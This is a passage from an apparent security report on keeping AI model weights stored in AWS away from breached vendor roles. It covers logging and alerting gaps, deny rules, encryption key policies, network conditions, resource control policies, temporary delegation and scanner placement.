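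This alert depends on CloudTrail's records of files being opened. CloudTrail classes these as data events, and AWS's *Logging data events* explains that customers have to turn on this logging and pay extra for it. Training jobs open so many files that logging all of them could be expensive, but a customer can limit logging to certain actions on certain buckets. Reads of the buckets that hold model weights are the obvious place to start. Data event logging can also record direct reads of disk snapshots, and CloudTrail records the sharing of a snapshot by default because that is a change of settings. EventBridge can raise alerts from all of these records.

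Refused requests are worth an alert too. If the scanner in the archive account tries to open a weights file and AWS refuses, the developer has lost nothing, but either the vendor's product has changed or someone is testing what the role can do.

A data platform opens files every day, so the team could instead set alerts for reads outside the usual folders, reads from a new network address, or much larger volumes than normal. An intruder who read the usual checkpoints at the usual pace would probably set off none of these alerts, so the developer would do better to keep checkpoints out of the connected bucket.

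Some of the automatic detection that AWS sells may miss a vendor's unusual activity. In November 2025, AWS (2025) extended CloudTrail Insights, which looks for unusual rates of activity, to data events. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for Insights events for trails* shows that it compares the rate of each action with the average for the whole account and names at most five identities. If training jobs open 3,000 files a minute and the cost tool, which has never opened a file before, suddenly opens 60 a minute, the account's total rises by only 2%.

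It is also unclear whether Insights measures the rate of reads. AWS said at launch that Insights counts only writes, but AWS's *Costs for Insights events* says that it analyses reads too. The cost page is probably more up to date, but a developer should test whether Insights covers reads before relying on it.

GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, is a better fit because it takes into account who made a request and from where. AWS says it can report an identity that uses a particular S3 action for the first time or from an unusual place. One such finding, for unusual bucket listing, has low severity by default, so a team that reviews only serious findings might miss it. According to AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection*, the service monitors file activity only in regions where the customer has enabled it.

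For a cheaper overview, AWS (2025) offers summaries of data events every five minutes. These can show who used a bucket and how often, which suits a regular review of each vendor role. They are too slow to be the only alarm, because a fast copy of a large model might take less than half an hour. For log searches, AWS directs new customers to its monitoring service, CloudWatch, because it closed CloudTrail Lake to them on 31 May 2026.

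An alert for a vendor role that comes back into use after months of inactivity is more helpful than an alert for every use. As AWS's *Trusted Relationship* notes, such events are very common, so alerting on all of them would be useless. Splunk, which sells log analysis software, has published a similar rule that flags the first time anyone uses a role in another account, though it doesn't officially support the rule.

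The inventory should also include any outside product that analyses these logs. The product may have its own vendor role, and an intruder who obtained its copy of the logs would learn where the weights are and which roles can open them.

The developer's logs show which vendor role opened a file, but not which person or program at the vendor used the role. An AWS walkthrough for tracing activity between accounts assumes that the administrator can read the logs on both sides, but a vendor's customer can't read the vendor's logs. The inventory should therefore list a security contact at each vendor who can say whether a request was genuine. If a cost tool has just opened a weights file, the developer should cut off the tool's role before asking the vendor about it, because a late cost report does little harm.

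## Controls that keep vendor roles away from weights

An intruder who takes over a vendor's software can also take on the vendor's role in the developer's cloud account. The developer can't prevent this without ending the vendor's access, but it can keep the role from exposing the weights. It can remove the role's permission to read them, remove its ability to decrypt them, or add a rule that denies requests for them.

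### Keeping weights in an account with no vendor role

If a developer keeps its weights in an AWS account where no vendor has a role, a breached vendor normally has no permission to read them, unless the bucket's own policy grants access to vendor roles in other accounts. Using a separate account also protects copies that a rule for one bucket would not cover, such as those on the disks of machines that serve models.

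Account separation fails if someone connects a vendor to the whole organisation. Tafani-Dereeper notes that customers can connect Datadog to all their AWS accounts at once. Depending on the method, a new weights account could then receive the vendor role automatically. Separation also fails if a team copies a checkpoint into a research account where vendors have roles.

The drawback is that outside scanners and monitoring products no longer cover the developer's most valuable account. The developer can use AWS's own tools there, such as Access Analyzer and GuardDuty, which don't require a vendor role.

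### Limiting vendors to descriptions

Wiz's *82% of companies unknowingly give 3rd parties access* advises customers never to give a vendor ReadOnlyAccess, because Wiz found no vendor that needed a policy that broad. It suggests ViewOnlyAccess instead, which gives no permission to open files.

This control suits monitoring and cost management products. Wiz warns that cutting permissions can interrupt a vendor's product, and recommends working with the vendor if the product is critical.

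The control is also easy to undo, because an engineer fixing a fault can add a permission in a minute. A permissions boundary, which is a second policy attached to the role, helps prevent this by capping what the role's other policies can grant. However, neither ViewOnlyAccess nor a boundary built from it removes passwords from machine settings.

### Denying access explicitly

A deny rule on the weights bucket blocks a vendor role even if that role has ReadOnlyAccess. A rule that names the vendor role stops working if an engineer reconnects the vendor under a new role name. Denying everyone except the few roles that train and serve models is safer, because it also blocks any vendor the developer connects later.

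The developer can put the denial in the bucket's policy, but anyone who can edit that policy can remove it. A service control policy is harder to remove, and it can also forbid the vendor role to copy disks. But it restricts only the organisation's own identities. In an example from Wiz's *How to use AWS Resource Control Policies*, a service control policy forbids deleting files from a bucket, but an intruder with administrator rights changes the bucket's policy to admit an outside account, then deletes the files from that account.

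The same reasoning applies to reading weights if the vendor role can change bucket policies. In Wiz's older study of customers' accounts, 15% of vendors had extensive rights to change resources.

A resource control policy applies to anyone who tries to reach the bucket, inside or outside the organisation. The common version checks only whether the caller belongs to the organisation, so it lets vendor roles through. A version that allows only named roles blocks any vendor role that isn't on the list.

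Resource control policies don't cover every place weights can be stored. They worked with five services when AWS introduced them in November 2024, according to Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service*. The list in AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* now has about sixty entries, including S3, container image stores and encryption keys, but not disk snapshots or shared file systems.

Neither kind of organisation-wide rule protects weights in the management account. Companies increasingly use that account for ordinary work. Datadog found that 14% of organisations ran machines in their management account in 2026, up from 9% a year earlier.

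A badly written deny rule can lock out everyone, including the training system. This happens often enough that AWS offers a ready-made policy for unlocking buckets whose owners have denied access to all users.

### Encrypting weights with a key the vendor can't use

A vendor role can't decrypt weights encrypted with a customer-managed key if the key's policy names only the training and serving roles. AWS's *How can I prevent IAM policies from allowing a user or role* covers switching from the default policy to this stricter kind. According to AWS, ordinary policies that deny use of the key still work under the stricter policy, so the developer can also use one to deny vendor roles as a second barrier.

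The protection applies to every copy encrypted with that key, including copies on disks and in disk snapshots. But a machine that downloads the weights may save them to a disk encrypted with a different key, and that key's policy then controls who can read the copy. So the developer has to check the key policy everywhere it stores weights.

The key's administrators, or a vendor role that can take over the account, could still get around this protection.

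### Restricting where credentials work

A network condition can stop an intruder from using a vendor's temporary credentials after copying them to another machine. The developer asks the vendor which network addresses its software uses and refuses requests from anywhere else. The condition has to cover requests for files as well as the request to take on the role. Otherwise, an intruder could obtain credentials inside the vendor's network and use them elsewhere.

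The best evidence for restricting vendor access to approved IP addresses comes from Okta, which sells login and identity software. Okta was a customer of Drift, the chatbot whose tokens intruders stole in August 2025. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes attempts to use a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce system. Salesforce refused them because they came from an unauthorised address, and Okta considers this restriction the most important reason it avoided a breach.

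Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also credits Okta's controls with protecting the company when intruders stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight. That case is weaker evidence because Okta doesn't mention any attempt to use its Gainsight token.

Restricting a vendor's access by IP address works only if the vendor uses a fairly fixed range of addresses and tells customers what it is, as Drift and Gainsight both did. Those two cases involved Salesforce tokens, not AWS roles, but the principle is the same. Okta says many software companies don't let customers restrict access by address.

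A network condition would probably have helped against the Klue intruder, who queried customers' systems from new addresses, but not against someone who ran the same queries from Klue's own machines.

Developers can also apply a network condition to a whole organisation. The blog One Cloud Please describes a resource control policy that blocks role requests and data access from unexpected networks. A broad network rule can easily interrupt normal work, so the policy needs exceptions for AWS's own services and for the role that decrypts disks.

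### Listing the outside accounts that may take on roles

Any engineer who can create a role can give an outside company access. A resource control policy can prevent this by blocking outside accounts from assuming roles unless they are on an approved list. Wiz notes that this stops both unapproved vendors and employees' personal accounts.

AWS's *Effectively implementing resource control policies in a multi-account environment* describes a stricter version, using a security scanner as its example. The customer tags each role the scanner needs. Only the scanner company's account can take on the tagged roles, and outsiders can't take on any others. If the rule only listed approved accounts, a trusted vendor could take on any role whose trust policy admitted it, including one an engineer had created in the wrong account.

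The rule does nothing if an approved vendor is breached. Its main value for weights is that a developer can give the account that holds them a version with no exceptions. If a vendor's template then creates a role in that account, nobody outside the organisation can use it.

The rule can fail in several ways:

- Anyone who can add the tag can create an exception. AWS's example uses a service control policy to let only one administrator role manage the tag.
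- AWS's sample covers only AssumeRole, the ordinary request to take on a role. Datadog considers this insufficient, because outsiders can also take on roles by federation, as Microsoft's Defender for Cloud does. The rule should cover those requests too.
- It doesn't apply to the management account.
- Protection ends if someone deletes the rule or moves the account out of its reach. Wiz warns that a badly written trust policy, harmless until then, would immediately become usable.

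AWS provides no trial mode for these rules, so a mistake can cut off a vendor the developer depends on. AWS recommends using Access Analyzer and CloudTrail to see which outsiders already assume roles, then applying the rule to test accounts first. When Wiz tried such a policy, the engineer whose request failed saw only a general "access denied" message. An engineer who doesn't know about the rule could waste hours looking for the cause, or try to fix the problem by broadening the trust policy.

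### Which controls have been tested

| Control | What the intruder would lack | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in an account with no vendor role | Permission to read | AWS's documentation |
| Vendor limited to descriptions | Permission to read | AWS's documentation |
| Explicit denial | A request that no rule refuses | AWS's documentation |
| Customer-managed key | The ability to decrypt | An AWS exercise in which removing a role from the key policy cut off its access |
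| Network condition | A place where stolen credentials work | Salesforce refusing Okta's stolen token |
| List of approved accounts | A trusted identity, if the vendor isn't on the list | Wiz's trial of a resource control policy |

Securosis also publishes an exercise in which readers try a resource control policy on a bucket tagged as sensitive. The policy checks only whether the caller belongs to the organisation, so the exercise wouldn't show that it stops a vendor role.

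Nobody appears to have published a test that imitates a breached vendor trying to read protected weights. For controls whose evidence is AWS's documentation, the developer missing a copy of the weights or writing a policy incorrectly is a bigger risk than AWS misapplying its own rules.

A developer can test for such gaps from an AWS account outside its organisation that stands in for the vendor's. From that account, the developer uses a copy of the vendor's role and tries to open a harmless file in each weight store, including disks and file systems.

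### How many organisations use these rules

In its November 2026 study, Datadog found that 55% of organisations used data perimeters on AWS, up from 40% in 2025. Most of them attached rules to individual resources:

| Where organisations put the rule | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| Private connections to AWS services | 13% | 19% |
| Service control policies | 0.7% | 2.3% |
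| Resource control policies | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Use of resource control policies quadrupled but is still tiny. In a sample of 5,000 organisations, 0.4% would be 20.

These figures don't measure protection against vendor roles. Datadog counted an organisation if any of its policies contained one of a dozen condition keys, which are facts about a request that a rule can check, such as the caller's organisation or network address. Rules that check the organisation let vendor roles in, and some other keys concern only requests made by AWS's own services. Datadog also counted three newer keys in 2026, which may explain a small part of the rise.

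The count also misses some useful protection. A denial that lists the roles allowed to read a bucket would normally use a condition key that isn't among Datadog's, and Datadog didn't examine the policies on encryption keys. The 55% could therefore include a developer with no protection against vendor breaches and leave out one with excellent protection.

### Sending data out instead of letting the vendor in

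A monitoring vendor doesn't need a role if a program in the developer's account sends the vendor measurements and logs. The developer decides what to send, and an intruder at the vendor gets only what was sent. The same approach works for cost management if the developer exports its bills and an inventory of its machines.

The developer has to maintain the program, and the vendor's product may lose features that depend on reading the account directly. If the vendor wrote the program, the developer also has to limit what the program can read, because the vendor's code runs inside the account.

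Sending data out protects weights only if the developer keeps passwords and checkpoints out of what it sends.

### Temporary access

For vendors that need access only occasionally, such as auditors, the developer can put an end date in the role's trust policy or create a role for each visit. With the same limits, a product that collects data every night would need approval every night, so its collection would no longer be fully automatic.

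AWS introduced temporary delegation in November 2025, which lets a vendor request access to a customer's account (AWS, 2025). The customer sees the requested permissions in AWS's console and can approve or refuse them. Access ends automatically after at most 12 hours. The first companies to adopt it included Databricks, the security vendors Rapid7 and SentinelOne, and the cost management company Archera. Vendors can use it only if they belong to one of AWS's partner programmes and sell a qualifying product in its marketplace, and AWS reviews the permissions they plan to request.

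Temporary delegation can replace standing access for set-up, maintenance and upgrades, but not for a vendor's daily work. According to AWS's *IAM temporary delegation*, a vendor can use its temporary access to create an ordinary role, which remains after that access ends. Siauw, Bansal and Botadra, in *Streamline customer onboarding and accelerate time-to-value with AWS IAM temporary delegation*, present this as the way to provide long-term access. A developer that approves a 12-hour request could therefore end up with a permanent vendor role.

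AWS requires every such role to have a permissions boundary, which the customer can review before approving the request. But according to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, the vendor registers one boundary for all its customers and can't adapt it for individual customers. If the product reads files in S3, the boundary can't exclude one developer's weights bucket, so the developer has to add its own denial or key policy.

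The vendor also can't receive any permission that the approver lacks, so a developer could have an administrator with no access to the weights approve all requests. That protects the weights during set-up but doesn't by itself limit a role that the vendor creates.

Wiz's *Top AWS re:Invent Announcements for Security Teams in 2025* (2025) called the feature "not immediately exciting" because it covered only connecting partners' products, but suggested it might lead to wider use of just-in-time access. The feature could be most useful for vendors that used to keep broad rights to create resources long after set-up, because their permanent roles can now be much narrower.

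### Products that have to read contents

Security scanners and data platforms work by reading contents, so a developer that refuses them this access loses some of what it pays for. Wiz's *Securing clouds, securely* argues that tools that check only settings miss risks that a scanner finds when it also looks at data and the software on machines.

The main control that vendors offer is running the scanner in the customer's account. Datadog's *Cloud Security Agentless Scanning* describes a version that sends Datadog only a list of installed software and some details about each machine. Lacework's *Agentless Workload Scanning* says the vendor can read only a bucket of results.

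Running the scanner inside the developer's account doesn't always remove the vendor role. The setup for Upwind, another security vendor, still creates read-only audit roles in that case, so the developer has to check what those roles can read.

Some vendors prefer to do the scanning themselves. Palo Alto Networks' *Outpost fundamentals and planning* recommends that most customers let the company host the scanner, because this costs them less and needs no upkeep. When the company hosts a scan for sensitive data, it can access the data itself, which it says it deletes afterwards. Customers that run the scanner themselves keep their data but can't scan services such as Snowflake and Office 365. Datadog says its hosted and customer-run versions produce the same findings, so customers that run the scanner themselves seem to lose little besides money and time.

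Datadog's hosted version, which is still in preview, reads a disk snapshot's contents directly through AWS, without sharing the snapshot with Datadog's account or copying it there. A developer that searches its vendor roles only for permission to share snapshots would therefore miss this access. Datadog says it keeps no copy of what it reads, but an intruder who could use the role could read the snapshots the same way.

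A scanner inside the developer's account has a different weakness, because the vendor supplies its software and may choose what it scans. Wiz cites the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in another company's software, as a reason to keep vendors' code out of sensitive environments. But a compromised scanner would have to send stolen weights out through the developer's own network, where a limit on outgoing traffic works. The developer can also block the scanner from sending anything except its results.

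Most vendor products don't need to read the weights. A scanner that looks for outdated software, for example, has no use for a two-terabyte file of numbers. The developer can put weights on a separate disk, encrypted with a key that the scanner can't use, and let it examine the rest of the machine. Datadog's customers can also choose a different version of its scanner for each account and filter what it scans. Wiz's *Agentless Scanning Best Practices* suggests letting the scanner decrypt data only during analysis. This shortens the time in which stolen credentials are useful, but an intruder who controls the scanner could start an analysis to decrypt the data.

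The scanner won't detect malware or a forgotten password on an excluded disk, so the developer should keep only weights there and check the disk with its own tools.

A developer can keep its weights away from a data platform's vendor by storing checkpoints outside the buckets the platform reads. This doesn't work if researchers train or evaluate models on the platform, because the platform then has to read and decrypt the weights. A key policy or deny rule that blocked the vendor would also block the researchers' work. In that case, the developer can allow only less valuable models on the platform, or run comparable software in its own account and maintain it itself.
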